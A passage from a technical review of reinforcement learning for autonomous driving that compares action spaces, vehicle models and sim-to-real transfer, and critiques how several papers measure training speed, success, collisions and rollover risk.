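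Their measure of training speed has another weakness. It counts the steps until the average episode reward reaches 60% of the highest value any agent achieved, but the reward favours long drives. A perfectly centred car close to its goal earns up to 150 points per step, while reaching the goal earns a single bonus of 200 and ends the episode. On straight routes, the relative agent with the wider limits had the highest average reward, about 26,000 points, but completed only 40% of its drives. An agent can therefore reach the 60% threshold early while still often failing to reach its goal.

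### Masks as a safety measure

A mask can also enforce a rule that the agent might otherwise learn imperfectly. Delavari and colleagues describe a system by Krasowski and colleagues that calculates every position surrounding vehicles could reach and blocks lane changes into those areas. If no safe choice remains, adaptive cruise control takes over. The agent had no collisions on the highD motorway data. Delavari and colleagues also describe a system that blocks overtaking on the right.

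An agent can accept a crash penalty in exchange for arriving sooner, but it cannot choose a command that the mask blocks, whatever the reward. This protection is only as reliable as the prediction used to decide which commands to block, and the fallback controller has to handle situations where the mask blocks every command.

### The same commands under different labels

The masked agent and the relative agent with limits of ±0.5 can do almost exactly the same things. From a steering value of 0.1, both can move to any value from −0.1 to 0.3. They differ only in how the policy specifies the new value. To move from 0.1 to 0.3, the masked agent selects "steer to 0.3", and the relative agent selects "steer 0.2 further to the right". Yet the relative agent reached the target reward in 1.02 million steps and the masked agent in 2.75 million.

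This is surprising because Delavari and colleagues chose a mask on the grounds that an agent can't learn what an output does if it sometimes means a steering value of −0.2 and sometimes 0.3. In the relative scheme, one output can lead to many steering values, but it always changes the steering by the same amount. That may be consistent enough for the agent to learn, since both agents also receive the current steering value as an input.

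Kalapos, Gór and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control*, found a similar effect on a small two-wheeled robot, which steers by turning its wheels at different speeds. They trained it with PPO in simulation to follow a lane, using four ways of turning the network's output into wheel speeds:

- wheel velocity: each wheel can turn forwards or backwards, from −1 to 1
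- positive only: each wheel turns forwards, from 0 to 1
- braking: each wheel turns forwards at 1 minus the network's output
- steering: one number sets the direction, and the robot always drives as fast as that direction allows

The "positive only" and "braking" versions allow the same wheel speeds, but an untrained network typically produces outputs around zero, so the robot starts out nearly stationary in "positive only" and at nearly full speed in "braking". The braking and steering versions led to good policies, while the other two led to worse ones after the same amount of training. Kalapos and colleagues conclude that constraining the commands helps, preferably with a bias towards useful behaviour. They support this only with learning curves, but the comparison of "positive only" and "braking" is informative because only the bias differs.

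With the steering version, the robot can't slow down without turning, and it can't stop, so it would run into any slower vehicle in its lane. When Kalapos and colleagues added such a vehicle, they switched to the braking version. The robot then learned to catch up with the vehicle and follow it at a short but safe distance. The two versions would have scored about equally well on a test of lane following alone.

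### More manoeuvres can make learning easier

Restricting the commands is not always better. The usual five manoeuvres in highway-env are to keep the lane, move left, move right, speed up and slow down. *Learning High-Level Decision Making with an Interaction-Aware Attention-Based Network in Autonomous Driving* (Contreras, Poh and colleagues, 2026) increases these to nine by splitting each one except keeping the lane into a half step and a full step, so the agent can, for instance, move half a lane to the left.

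On a simulated motorway, the PPO agent with nine manoeuvres earned more reward than the one with five from about 100,000 training steps onwards, and it improved steadily over the million steps of training. The reward of the agent with five manoeuvres dropped sharply several times. Contreras and colleagues attribute the difference to the controllers below the policy, which can reach each new target more easily when it is closer to the current speed or position. They suggest that this makes crashes less likely, but for this comparison they report only training reward, not collision rates.

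The finer action set may introduce a new error. If "half left" sends the car to a position between two lanes, the agent can stay there and block both. An agent with five manoeuvres crosses the lane marking only when changing lanes. The reward would not correct this error unless it penalised driving between lanes, and the motorway reward that Contreras and colleagues give has terms only for speed, collisions, staying on the road and using the right-hand lane.

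### Why continuous commands become abrupt

A continuous policy could drive smoothly, since it can choose any value between the limits, but it may switch rapidly between extremes. One reason is that many policies explore by drawing each command from a normal distribution and replacing any value beyond the limits with the nearest limit. If the limits are −1 and 1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, about 32% of the draws fall outside the limits and become full commands.

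*DriveZero* instead uses a Beta distribution, which produces only values between 0 and 1, and scales them to the allowed range. Two parameters determine the distribution's shape. When both are 0.5, it is U-shaped and 41% of commands fall in the highest or lowest tenth of the range, compared with about 6% when both are 2 and it has a single peak in the middle. *DriveZero* keeps both parameters above 1, as *CaRL* does, to avoid giving too much weight to extreme commands. After training, the car uses the peak of the distribution instead of a random draw. *DriveZero* doesn't compare the Beta distribution with a normal one, so the effect of this choice on the driving is unknown.

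The reward can also favour abrupt commands. The fastest way to cover a fixed distance and stop is to accelerate fully and then brake fully. If the agent is rewarded only for speed, small errors in its estimates can make it switch between full acceleration and full braking from one step to the next.

In *Learning from Simulation, Racing in Reality* (2020), Chisari, Liniger and colleagues tried to prevent such jitter on a 1:43-scale model race car. The car takes a motor command and a steering angle 100 times per second. Their policy sets how fast each of these changes, and the software adds their current values to the state. Control engineers call this lifting the inputs. At the highest rate the policy can set, the steering takes 0.2 s, or 20 steps, to go from one side to the other.

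Lifting makes it easier to penalise jitter without penalising steering. In a long bend, the steering angle is large but constant, so its rate of change is zero and is not penalised. A penalty on the angle would encourage the agent to steer less than the bend requires.

Chisari and colleagues used SAC to train four policies with lifted inputs. They added the penalty on large rates of change either to the reward or directly to the formula that updates the policy. Another policy had a penalty on its neural network's weights, a common way to prevent overfitting. The jitter column shows how abruptly the motor command varies, measured by its second derivative.

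| Penalty | Lap time in simulation | Motor jitter in simulation | Lap time on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 s | 666 | 13.5 s |
| On the network's weights | 9.8 s | 550 | 13.2 s |
| On the commands, in the reward | 11.3 s | 126 | Not reported because it drove badly |
| On the commands, in the policy update | 9.8 s | 221 | 11.4 s |

In simulation, the policy with the penalty in its update was only 0.2 s faster per lap than the one without any penalty, but on the real car it was 2.1 s faster. The smoother policy also spent less time outside the track limits, 1.07 s per lap compared with 2.15 s. Chisari and colleagues explain that rapid inputs cause effects that their simulator leaves out, such as weight shifting between the wheels. A jittery policy therefore relies more on the least accurate part of the simulation.

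Adding the penalty to the reward produced the smoothest motor commands but slow learning and slow laps. According to Chisari and colleagues, the agent then has to work out whether a low reward came from a bad position on the track or from an excessive command. Adding the penalty to the policy update instead does not affect the estimates of future reward.

Chisari and colleagues never trained a racing policy without lifting, so their experiment doesn't show how much it contributed. Lifting is not enough by itself, since the policy without a penalty also had lifted inputs and produced the most jitter. Even the best policy steered aggressively and was smooth mainly in its use of the motor.

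### How often the agent decides

The time between decisions varies from 0.01 s for the model race car to 0.04 s in CommonRoad-RL and 0.2 s in *DriveZero*. The simulator can calculate the car's motion in shorter steps and hold each command until the next decision, which is called action repeat.

Longer intervals between decisions delay the response to a hazard. If a lorry pulls out just after a decision, a car at 30 m/s travels 1.2 m before its next decision at an interval of 0.04 s, 6 m at 0.2 s and 30 m at 1 s. The interval also limits how finely a policy can adjust the car. In *DriveZero*, the strongest braking jerk is −8 m/s³, so one decision can change the acceleration by up to 1.6 m/s², four times as much as in CommonRoad-RL.

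But longer intervals can help an untrained agent explore. If it picks a new random acceleration every 0.04 s, the choices mostly cancel out and the car stays close to its original speed. If it holds each choice for five steps, the typical change in speed after a few seconds is √5, or about 2.2, times as large. The agent therefore encounters more varied situations, including more crashes. It also makes fewer decisions per drive, so working out which ones led to the result is easier.

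Action repeat also lengthens the effective horizon in seconds unless the designer lowers the discount factor γ. If the agent holds each command for five steps, γ must fall from 0.99 to about 0.95 to keep the same horizon. A comparison that changes only the interval therefore also changes how much weight the agent gives to later rewards.

None of the experiments above varied the interval on its own, but one result from *DriveZero* suggests that single decisions matter. At each decision, an optional search draws up to 63 alternatives to the policy's preferred command, simulates each for five steps and switches only if one is clearly better by the search's own estimate. Without retraining, this raised the nuPlan score from 90.0 to 91.1 on a set of hard scenarios with replayed traffic, but it made no difference on the same scenarios with IDM traffic.

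### Does the action space matter less than the reward?

Wang and colleagues concluded from their motorway experiment that it does. Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, are more cautious. They found that researchers choose states, actions and rewards largely by experience, without theoretical support. They also found that changing any of the three could substantially change the policy, but they don't rank them.

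Delavari and colleagues' experiment contradicts a general ranking of action spaces. With the reward fixed, widening the relative agent's steering limits cut its completed drives from 43 to 20 out of 55. Chance may account for part of this gap, but the gap is about as large as the difference between the highest and lowest goal-reaching rates among Wang and colleagues' agents.

Agents with similar success rates can also differ in ways that matter in use. The fixed and masked agents completed the same number of drives, but one needed twice as much training as the other. Two of the racing policies had almost the same lap time in simulation but differed by two seconds on the track. The small robot could follow a lane equally well with or without the ability to stop. Each difference showed up only when someone measured something else or changed the task.

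The question may not have a single answer, because the choice of commands interacts with the choice of reward. Kalapos and colleagues also compared two rewards, one for distance travelled and one mainly for facing in the right direction. With the braking and steering commands, the two rewards produced equally good policies. With the less constrained commands, the distance reward did better, because agents trained with the direction reward never learned to drive fast.

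## Changing the vehicle model inside the simulator

Wang and colleagues' point-mass agent crashed less often than their bicycle agent, but each was tested only on the vehicle model it had trained with, so the result doesn't show which agent drove better. Later experiments swapped policies between vehicle models or used existing planners to control a vehicle that can skid or tip over.

### Equations of the point mass and the bicycle

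The state of a point mass is its position (x, y) and its velocity. The policy commands an acceleration in each direction, within the grip of the tyres:

- d²x/dt² = a_x
- d²y/dt² = a_y
- √(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μg

Here μ is the friction coefficient, roughly 0.9 on a dry road and 0.4 on a slippery one, and g is 9.81 m/s². The limit applies to braking and turning combined, so a car that brakes hard has little grip left for a bend.

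The documentation of f1tenth-gym-jax, a simulator for small race cars, gives these equations for the kinematic bicycle model:

- dx/dt = v × cos ψ
- dy/dt = v × sin ψ
- dψ/dt = (v / L) × tan δ
- dv/dt = a
- dδ/dt = u

The speed is v, the heading is ψ, the steering angle is δ, and the wheelbase, the distance between the axles, is L. The policy sets the acceleration a and the steering rate u. The rear wheel always rolls in the direction it points.

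Suppose a stationary car has to move into the next lane, 3.5 m to the left. A point mass can accelerate sideways at 8 m/s², start braking halfway across and arrive after 1.3 s without moving forwards. In the bicycle model, the first three equations all have v as a factor, so a stationary car can turn its front wheel but can't move sideways or rotate. Once it rolls, it follows a circle of radius L / tan δ. With a wheelbase of 2.6 m and a maximum steering angle of 30°, the smallest radius is about 4.5 m. If the car steers fully left and then fully right, it needs about 7 m of road to change lanes.

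At higher speeds, the bicycle model allows motions that a point mass can't make. A car using the bicycle model can drive round the circle of 4.5 m radius at 20 m/s, even though this takes a sideways acceleration of v²/R, or 89 m/s², about ten times what dry tyres provide. A point mass with μ = 0.9 can't turn with a radius below 45 m at that speed. Neither model is therefore easier in general, which is consistent with the result on the racing track, where only a bicycle agent got round the first bend.

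### What a dynamic model adds

Both of these models calculate the car's motion directly from the command. A dynamic model first calculates the forces on the car, then uses the car's mass to calculate how it moves in response. The model's state also includes the yaw rate (how fast the car is rotating) and either the sideways velocity or the slip angle (the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel).

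A tyre produces a sideways force only when it points slightly away from the direction in which it is moving. The angle between the two directions is the tyre's slip angle. The force grows with this angle at first, then levels off and may fall. The car therefore starts to turn a moment after the front wheels do, runs wide when the front tyres reach their limit, and can spin when the rear tyres reach theirs.

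Dynamic models vary in how much of this they include. The documentation page *Dynamic Bicycle Model* describes a model with a linear tyre, whose force keeps growing with the slip angle, and load transfer between the axles when the car brakes or accelerates. A purely linear tyre never loses its grip, so it reproduces the delayed response but not a skid. CommonRoad's *Vehicle Models and Cost Functions* describes models ranging from a point mass to a multi-body model.

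A more detailed vehicle model takes more computing time. According to *High-Speed Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Using a Simple Dynamic Model* (2017), wheel speeds change within a few milliseconds, so the simulator needs correspondingly short time steps. Some dynamic models also become unstable in stop-and-go traffic, because the usual formula for the slip angle divides by the forward speed.

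### Where the bicycle model stops being accurate

In 2017, Polack and colleagues tested how hard a car can corner before the kinematic bicycle model becomes misleading, a comparison they describe again in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (Polack, Altché and colleagues, 2018). They drove a detailed model with nine degrees of freedom round curves of constant radius at different speeds and recorded the steering angle it needed. In the bicycle model, that angle depends only on the radius, so the bicycle model no longer described the car once the detailed model needed a clearly different angle.

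*A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) presents a limit on sideways acceleration as a criterion for choosing between the kinematic model and a more complex one. For the kinematic model, the sideways acceleration should stay below 0.5μg, or half of what the tyres can provide. Since the sideways acceleration at speed v on a curve of radius R is v²/R, the tightest curve for which the model is valid has a radius of v² / (0.5μg).

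| Speed | Smallest valid radius, friction 0.9 | Smallest valid radius, friction 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 23 m | 51 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 91 m | 204 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 204 m | 459 m |

At 20 m/s on a dry road, a car with a 2.6 m wheelbase reaches the limit with 1.6° of steering. It can use the full 30° only below about 4.5 m/s (16 km/h).

Ordinary driving stays within these limits. If the sideways acceleration follows a sine wave, moving 3.5 m sideways in a 4 s lane change produces a peak of 1.4 m/s², compared with a limit of 4.4 m/s² on a dry road. The same lane change exceeds the limit if it takes less than about 2.2 s, or about 3.3 s on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.4. The model is therefore least accurate in the emergency manoeuvres that often determine whether a car crashes.

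The criterion comes from steady cornering and doesn't cover braking in a bend. The planner that Polack and colleagues built around it limits the steering angle at each speed but also allows braking at 8 m/s². With a friction coefficient of 0.9, braking that hard while cornering at the criterion's limit would take a total acceleration of 9.1 m/s², slightly more than the 8.8 m/s² available.

A simpler model can do better near the car's handling limits if its acceleration bounds are realistic. *High-Speed Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Using a Simple Dynamic Model* samples a detailed model to find which accelerations the car can reach, then uses them to bound a point mass. *A Simple Dynamic Model for Aggressive, Near-Limits Trajectory Planning* (2017) compares a planner that uses acceleration bounds with one that uses a kinematic bicycle model. On a simulated circuit, the two took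 similar computing time, but the planner with acceleration bounds drove much faster through bends, at close to 1 g, and had a smaller maximum deviation from its path. Both planners optimise a trajectory at every step and involve no learning.

### Two policies exchange cars

*SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a learned policy depends on its vehicle model. Its simulator loads road layouts from Waymo's recordings and can move the cars with either a kinematic bicycle model or an articulated car model in NVIDIA's PhysX physics engine. The articulated car has a body, suspension, steering joints and four spinning wheels.

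They trained one policy on each model with PPO, using the same 128 road layouts, observations, reward and training settings. Both policies command throttle, brake and steering 30 times per second, so either can drive the other's car without converting the commands. Each policy then drove both cars on 64 new layouts with 624 vehicles in total. The same policy controlled every vehicle in a scene.

| Trained on | Tested on | Reached the goal | Collided |
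|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Bicycle | 100.0% | 3.4% |
| Bicycle | PhysX | 47.3% | 14.7% |
| PhysX | PhysX | 80.1% | 4.6% |
| PhysX | Bicycle | 99.5% | 48.2% |

The bicycle policy reached 52.7 percentage points fewer of its goals in the PhysX car than in the bicycle model it trained on. About 20 of these points arise because the PhysX car is harder to drive; even the policy trained on it reached only 80.1% of its goals. Training on the wrong model accounts for the other 33 points, which are the gap between the two policies in the PhysX car. It also tripled the collision rate in that car.

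Each policy clearly drove better than the other in the vehicle model it was trained on. With the bicycle model, the PhysX policy collided 14 times as often as the policy trained on that model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the PhysX policy steers too much because it compensates for forces that the bicycle model lacks. They read the 99.5% in the last row as evidence that a policy trained on richer dynamics also works on simpler ones, but the collision rate contradicts this.

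### How a car can crash and still succeed

The success and collision rates can both be high because collisions and other violations don't end a test run, a setting that Zhu and colleagues call "invincible mode". An agent succeeds if it comes within 3 m of its goal during the 50 s episode. It counts as having collided if it touches another vehicle with a force above 25 N, roughly the weight of a 2.5 kg bag. At least 298 of the 624 agents in the last row must have hit another vehicle and still reached their goal.

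The setting keeps the two measures separate, but it makes the success rate a poor guide to safe driving. It may also favour the bicycle model, which has no contact response. When two PhysX cars collide, they push each other off course, but two bicycle cars can probably drive on unaffected. This could explain part of the 20-point difference in difficulty. The results don't include how often agents left the road.

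Zhu and colleagues don't report how many seeds they used, and they describe only one policy per vehicle model. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 33 or 45 points, but the exact figures could change in a second run. The PhysX policy learned from about 157 million steps, which takes a little over two hours because the simulator runs 19,250 steps per second with 256 scenes of 16 vehicles each. Training both policies with five seeds each would take less than a day on one graphics card.

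### The wet-road test

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a policy benefits from knowing how slippery the road is. They trained two policies in the PhysX car, one of them only on dry asphalt. The other had a wet road in 10% of its scenes and received the road surface and water depth as inputs.

The last column of the table shows the deceleration needed to avoid a crash. The simulator computes it as the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap to the other vehicle. It records the highest value for each agent and averages these over all agents.

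| Road | Policy | Reached the goal | Collided | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Trained with wet roads | 77.2% | 5.1% | 37.1 m/s² |
| Dry | Trained on dry roads only | 77.9% | 6.3% | 50.2 m/s² |
| 0.5 mm of water | Trained with wet roads | 77.9% | 5.9% | 27.8 m/s² |
| 0.5 mm of water | Trained on dry roads only | 78.0% | 6.3% | 58.7 m/s² |
| 2 mm of water | Trained with wet roads | 8.2% | 0.6% | 0.9 m/s² |
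| 2 mm of water | Trained on dry roads only | 8.0% | 1.0% | 1.0 m/s² |

The wet-road training did not change how many agents reached their goals, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. On the moderately wet road, it halved the average deceleration needed, which they interpret as gentler braking. But a few near-contacts can dominate this average, because a car closing at 5 m/s on another 0.4 m ahead would need to brake at 31 m/s². The policy trained with wet roads also did better on the dry road, where its extra information shouldn't matter, so part of its advantage may come from ordinary differences between training runs.

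The choice of roads made a clear result unlikely. With 0.5 mm of water, the friction coefficient is still 0.86. The ground in the simulator limits friction to 1.0 even when the road is dry, so the water lengthens an ideal stop from 50 km/h by less than 2 m. With 2 mm, the coefficient is 0.001 and the cars can barely drive. Zhu and colleagues didn't test a coefficient in between, such as 0.4, where careful driving should help most.

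The paper is also unclear about whether wet roads changed how the car handled during training. One part describes applying each scene's friction to the tyres, but another says that the simulator passes differences in friction to the policy only as an input. In the second case, the policy would have received information that the road was wet, but the car would not have slid any more than on a dry road. The collapse with 2 mm of water shows that friction affected the cars at least during that test.

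### The PhysX car is also an approximation

The PhysX car is more detailed than the bicycle model, but it has no full tyre model. Zhu and colleagues apply damping forces to the body, which oppose sliding and rotation, in place of the sideways forces that tyres produce when they slip. The damping doesn't depend on the road surface, so the car still resists sliding where the tyres have no grip.

They set the car's 20 parameters by making it imitate the simulated car built into NVIDIA's Isaac Sim in 139 scripted manoeuvres. They didn't use measurements from a real car, and they haven't checked the friction model against measured braking or cornering forces. The fitted suspension stiffness of 1,081 N/m is implausible as printed, because a quarter of the 1,800 kg body would compress such a spring by about 4 m. The simulated suspension may rest on its stops or start out compressed, or the printed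 value may be in a different unit.

Other differences between the two cars make it harder to say what caused the drop to 47.3%. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to the missing tyre slip and suspension in the bicycle model, but they didn't add these one at a time. The main text gives both cars a steering limit of 30°, while the table of parameters lists 25.8° for the PhysX car. If the table is right, the PhysX car's tightest turn has a radius of 5.4 m instead of 4.5 m, and some agents trained on the bicycle model may have missed their turns for that reason alone.

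The cross-evaluation therefore shows that a policy can depend heavily on its vehicle model. Finding out whether the PhysX policy would drive a real car better would require tests on real vehicles.

### The controller inside nuPlan

A nuPlan planner submits a list of future positions and headings that a car may not be able to follow. Karnchanachari and colleagues added a controller to make the motion feasible and to stop planners from cheating, for instance by placing the car on the other side of an obstacle.

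The controller first uses a linear quadratic regulator (LQR) to choose commands that balance the squared distance from the planned path against the size of the commands. A kinematic bicycle model then turns these commands into motion. Users can replace the regulator with a more accurate version, or choose perfect tracking, which moves the car exactly as planned.

Because the bicycle model has no limit on grip, nuPlan doesn't directly penalise a plan that would make a real car skid. If the car stays on the road, keeps to the speed limit and avoids other vehicles, cornering too hard can lower only its comfort score, which has the lowest weight in the average.

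### A lorry that can tip over

*Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planning for Distributed Electric-drive Trucks* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces nuPlan's car with a lorry. Its benchmark, nuTruck, simulates an 8 m, 10.5-tonne vehicle with six wheels that steer and drive independently. The model calculates tyre forces and how the load shifts between the wheels. It agrees well with TruckSim, a commercial simulator. Over 15 s of driving, their positions differed by an average of about 0.25 m in each direction.

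The benchmark measures the risk of tipping by the load transfer ratio, which is the difference between the loads on the left and right wheels divided by the total load. If both sides carry the same load at rest, the ratio in a bend is

2 × a_y × h / (g × w),

where a_y is the sideways acceleration, h is the height of the centre of gravity (1.5 m) and w is the distance between the left and right wheels (2.03 m). At a ratio of 1, the inner wheels carry no load. Miao and colleagues count anything above 0.9 as a rollover, which corresponds to about 6 m/s². Tyres with friction of 0.9 would still grip at that point, so the lorry tips before it slides. In a bend with a radius of 15 m, it reaches a ratio of 1 at only 36 km/h. The kinematic bicycle model has no height, so it cannot represent this at all.

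Miao and colleagues first had a controller follow collision-free paths. These drives scored 96 out of 100 in nuPlan's car and 78 in the lorry, or 66 when the score also counted rollover. A controller designed to prevent rollover raised the 66 to 70 but followed the paths less closely.

They then tested seven planners. IDM and PDM follow hand-written rules. Plan-R1 learned from human drives and then improved through reinforcement learning, but without lorry dynamics. Four versions of the *CaRL* planner trained with PPO on the simulated lorry. The scores below are for replayed traffic.

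| Planner | Reinforcement learning | Score without rollover | Score with rollover | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | None | 60 | 40 | 77 |
| PDM | None | 57 | 19 | 60 |
| Plan-R1 | Without lorry dynamics | 74 | 8 | 89 |
| Plan-R1 with rollover-preventing controller | Without lorry dynamics | 72 | 43 | 88 |
| *CaRL*, 12 separate commands | In the lorry | 68 | 56 | 71 |
| *CaRL*, one torque and three steering angles | In the lorry | 67 | 54 | 77 |
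| *CaRL*, rear wheels steer against the front | In the lorry | 71 | 64 | 75 |
| *CaRL*, rear wheels fixed | In the lorry | 82 | 62 | 86 |

Plan-R1 ranks second among the planners on the usual score but last when the score includes rollover. The two best *CaRL* versions also swap ranks. The version with fixed rear wheels makes more progress but needs larger steering angles, which produce more abrupt sideways accelerations.

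Training in the lorry probably contributed to the good results of the *CaRL* versions, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because these agents also command the wheels directly, while the other planners submit paths to a controller. For Plan-R1, changing the controller alone raised the score with rollover from 8 to 43. Miao and colleagues report no test in which a *CaRL* agent trained in a car drove the lorry.

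The *CaRL* agents also had no direct incentive to avoid tipping, because their reward contained no term for rollover. Miao and colleagues attribute the agents' caution to the comfort term and the network's smooth output. The agents completed more of their routes as training went on, but late in training they also drove faster and came closer to tipping.

### Driving near the limit of grip

In *DynLimit*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a manoeuvre needs nearly all the available grip. They tested three conventional controllers, none of which uses reinforcement learning, in a car with a dynamic model. Pure Pursuit steers towards a point 12 m ahead on the path. Stanley corrects the car's distance from the path. The third, a lattice planner, chooses between several nearby paths and follows its choice with Pure Pursuit. All three use the same speed control.

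The tests cover eight types of manoeuvre, such as braking, cornering and slalom, each under three friction conditions and at five levels of difficulty. In most of them, difficulty is the acceleration the prescribed path requires divided by μg, so a difficulty of 1 requires all the tyres' grip. Of the 120 tasks, Pure Pursuit completed 53, the lattice planner 49 and Stanley 46.

On simple curves, all three controllers passed every test at levels of 0.5 and 0.7 and failed every test at 1.1 and 1.3. The kinematic model is valid only up to 0.5, so a car can still get round a bend at levels where the model no longer describes it accurately. The controllers constantly correct their errors, which makes up for some of the model's inaccuracy. Constant correction may also help a learned policy, although in *SceneFactory* the bicycle policy's corrections were often not enough.

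At a level of 0.9, Stanley passed two of the three curve tests, the lattice planner passed one, and Pure Pursuit passed none. In one of the tests that Stanley passed, a corner of Pure Pursuit's car crossed the road edge by 0.09 mm. Stanley's car slid more, reaching a slip angle of 15° against 11°, but stayed 1.6 m inside the edge. A pass rate near the limit can therefore depend on tiny differences, and a car that slides more isn't necessarily less safe.

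The ranking also depends on the manoeuvre. Stanley completed more curves than Pure Pursuit (8 of 15 compared with 6), but fewer tasks that combine braking and steering (5 compared with 11). The lattice planner completed 10 of the combined tasks but no slalom or double lane change.

Xiao and colleagues used a single dynamic model and deliberately didn't calibrate it to any real car, so the pass counts apply only to that model. But their platform accepts any algorithm that outputs steering, throttle and brake, so it could run a policy trained with the bicycle model and one trained with PhysX through the same tasks. This would show the level of grip at which each policy begins to fail, which the success rates in *SceneFactory* don't show.

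## Policies trained in simulation and driven on real model cars

*SceneFactory* transferred policies only from one simulated car to another. Racing small cars is the clearest test of simulation-trained policies on real hardware. Racing keeps the tyres near their limit of grip, where simple vehicle models are least accurate, so modelling errors soon cause slow laps or crashes. Repeating the same lap gives researchers dozens of comparable measurements in a few minutes, and crashing a car that weighs a few kilograms costs little.

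Many groups use F1TENTH, a research platform built around remote-controlled cars about a tenth of full size. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test randomisation, commands, observations and actuator modelling separately. Every policy trained in simulation and then drove the real car without further training.

### Fitting the simulator to the car

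The track is L-shaped, 17 m long and 1 m wide, and a motion-capture system measures the car's position and heading. The simulator uses a dynamic model with one front and one rear wheel and a standard formula for the tyre forces. It also includes the delay of the steering motor:

dδ/dt = (δ_ref − δ) / T

Here δ_ref is the steering angle that the policy commands, δ is the actual angle and T is a time constant. After a sudden change in δ_ref, the wheels complete 63% of the turn in time T. A second equation of the same form describes how the wheel speed follows the commanded speed. The paper doesn't list the time constants, but if T were 0.1 s, a car at 3 m/s would travel 30 cm, almost a third of the track's width, before its wheels had turned 63% of the way.

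To fit the model, Czechmanowski and colleagues recorded 36 minutes of expert driving on several tracks. They started the model from a recorded state, ran it for 85 measurements (0.85 s) and adjusted its parameters until its path matched the real one as closely as possible. Small errors in each step grow over the run, so this method penalises them more than comparing only one step ahead would.

The reward is the distance in metres that the car advances along the centreline, minus 1 point for leaving the track. At 3 m/s the car earns 0.15 points per 0.05 s step, so it recovers the deduction in a third of a second. The lost progress is probably the larger penalty. The simulator moves a car that leaves the track to a random position, and if this ends the episode, the agent loses future rewards worth about 15 points at the discount factor of 0.99. PPO trained each policy for 120 million steps,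 or 69 days of simulated driving.

### Safer but slower with more randomisation

Even a fitted model differs from the real car, and the grip of a floor changes with dust and temperature. Domain randomisation prepares the policy for these differences by changing the simulated car at the start of every episode. Czechmanowski and colleagues varied either the friction alone or all the parameters of the vehicle model, including mass and weight distribution. They multiplied the parameters by random factors with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, 2, 5 or 10%.

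Each policy then drove 20 laps on the real track. Besides lap times, Czechmanowski and colleagues measured an off-track error, which adds up the car's distance outside the boundary over time. A car that is 2 cm outside for a tenth of a second has an error of 0.002 m·s.

As friction varied more in training, laps tended to become slower and the off-track error smaller. Varying all the parameters had a similar effect, but these policies were slower and had a larger off-track error than those trained with varied friction alone.

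Czechmanowski and colleagues attribute the lost speed to the policy's lack of memory. It sees only the current state and the last commands, so it can't work out from the car's earlier responses how much grip the car has, and must choose a speed that suits every car it was trained on. The highest speed in a bend grows with the square root of the friction. A policy trained with 10% variation in friction would therefore have to take bends about 11% more slowly to be safe when friction is two standard deviations below average, compared with about 2% for one trained with 2% variation. The researchers chose 2% variation for their remaining tests.

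Designers can also let a second policy choose the disturbances. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) trained an adversary that could alter the acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum. When the adversary's reward was exactly what the driving policy lost, it tended to disturb the car as strongly as it could. The driving policy then became too cautious, stopped improving while it still performed poorly, or learned to handle only the strongest disturbances. Ma and colleagues gave the adversary extra reward for small disturbances to prevent this. They report fewer collisions and more efficient driving than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation based on the dynamics of a full-size test car.

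### Actuators and commands

The table shows the results of Czechmanowski and colleagues on the real track, over 20 laps each. The fastest lap counts only if the car stayed within the boundaries.

| Driver | Fastest lap | Average lap | Off-track error per lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 5.561 s | 5.768 s | 0.0022 m·s |
| Policy trained without actuator delays | 6.430 s | 6.785 s | 0.0012 m·s |
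| Policy that doesn't see the bends ahead | 5.598 s | 5.812 s | 0.0018 m·s |
| Model predictive control | 5.639 s | 5.804 s | 0.0008 m·s |
| Human expert | 5.847 s | 5.939 s | 0.0197 m·s |

Leaving the actuator delays out of the simulator added one second, or 18%, to the lap time. The base policy, which trained with the delays, learned to steer earlier to allow for the wheels' late response. The policy trained without them turned too late on the real track. It didn't drive more dangerously, however, and its off-track error was about half that of the base policy.

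The same problem occurs in full-size cars. Ma and colleagues found that the steering response of their test vehicle caused much of the mismatch with their bicycle model. In training, they had assumed that the steering follows every command perfectly.

The base policy sets how quickly the wheel speed changes, much like the lifted inputs of Chisari and colleagues. An alternative policy that set the wheel speed directly earned about the same reward in simulation, but on the real track it often went more than 20 cm over the boundary and couldn't complete ten laps without crashing. Czechmanowski and colleagues attribute this to abrupt commands. The base policy can change the wheel speed at no more than 5 m/s², the highest acceleration along the direction of travel in the recorded driving. This limit also keeps the car closer to the conditions for which they fitted the model.

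The choice of observations had little effect on lap time. One policy received the curvature and width of the track ahead, while the other received only its position along the track and had to memorize the bends. Their average lap times differed by 0.04 s. Memorizing the bends was enough here because the training and test tracks were the same.

### Close to the best controller, faster than a human

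Model predictive control (MPC) uses a vehicle model while driving. At every step, it calculates the best commands for the next few seconds and applies only the first. Czechmanowski and colleagues used the simulator's vehicle model in their MPC. It planned 2.67 s ahead, less than half a lap, and its objective included extra terms for smooth commands and limited slip.

The learned policy's fastest lap was 0.078 s faster than the MPC's, but its average lap was only 0.036 s faster. Lap times had a standard deviation of 0.10 s for the policy and 0.17 s for the MPC. With 20 laps each, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.04 s, so the difference could be due to chance. The MPC also had less than half the off-track error. The policy therefore matched the MPC, but the results don't clearly show it was better.

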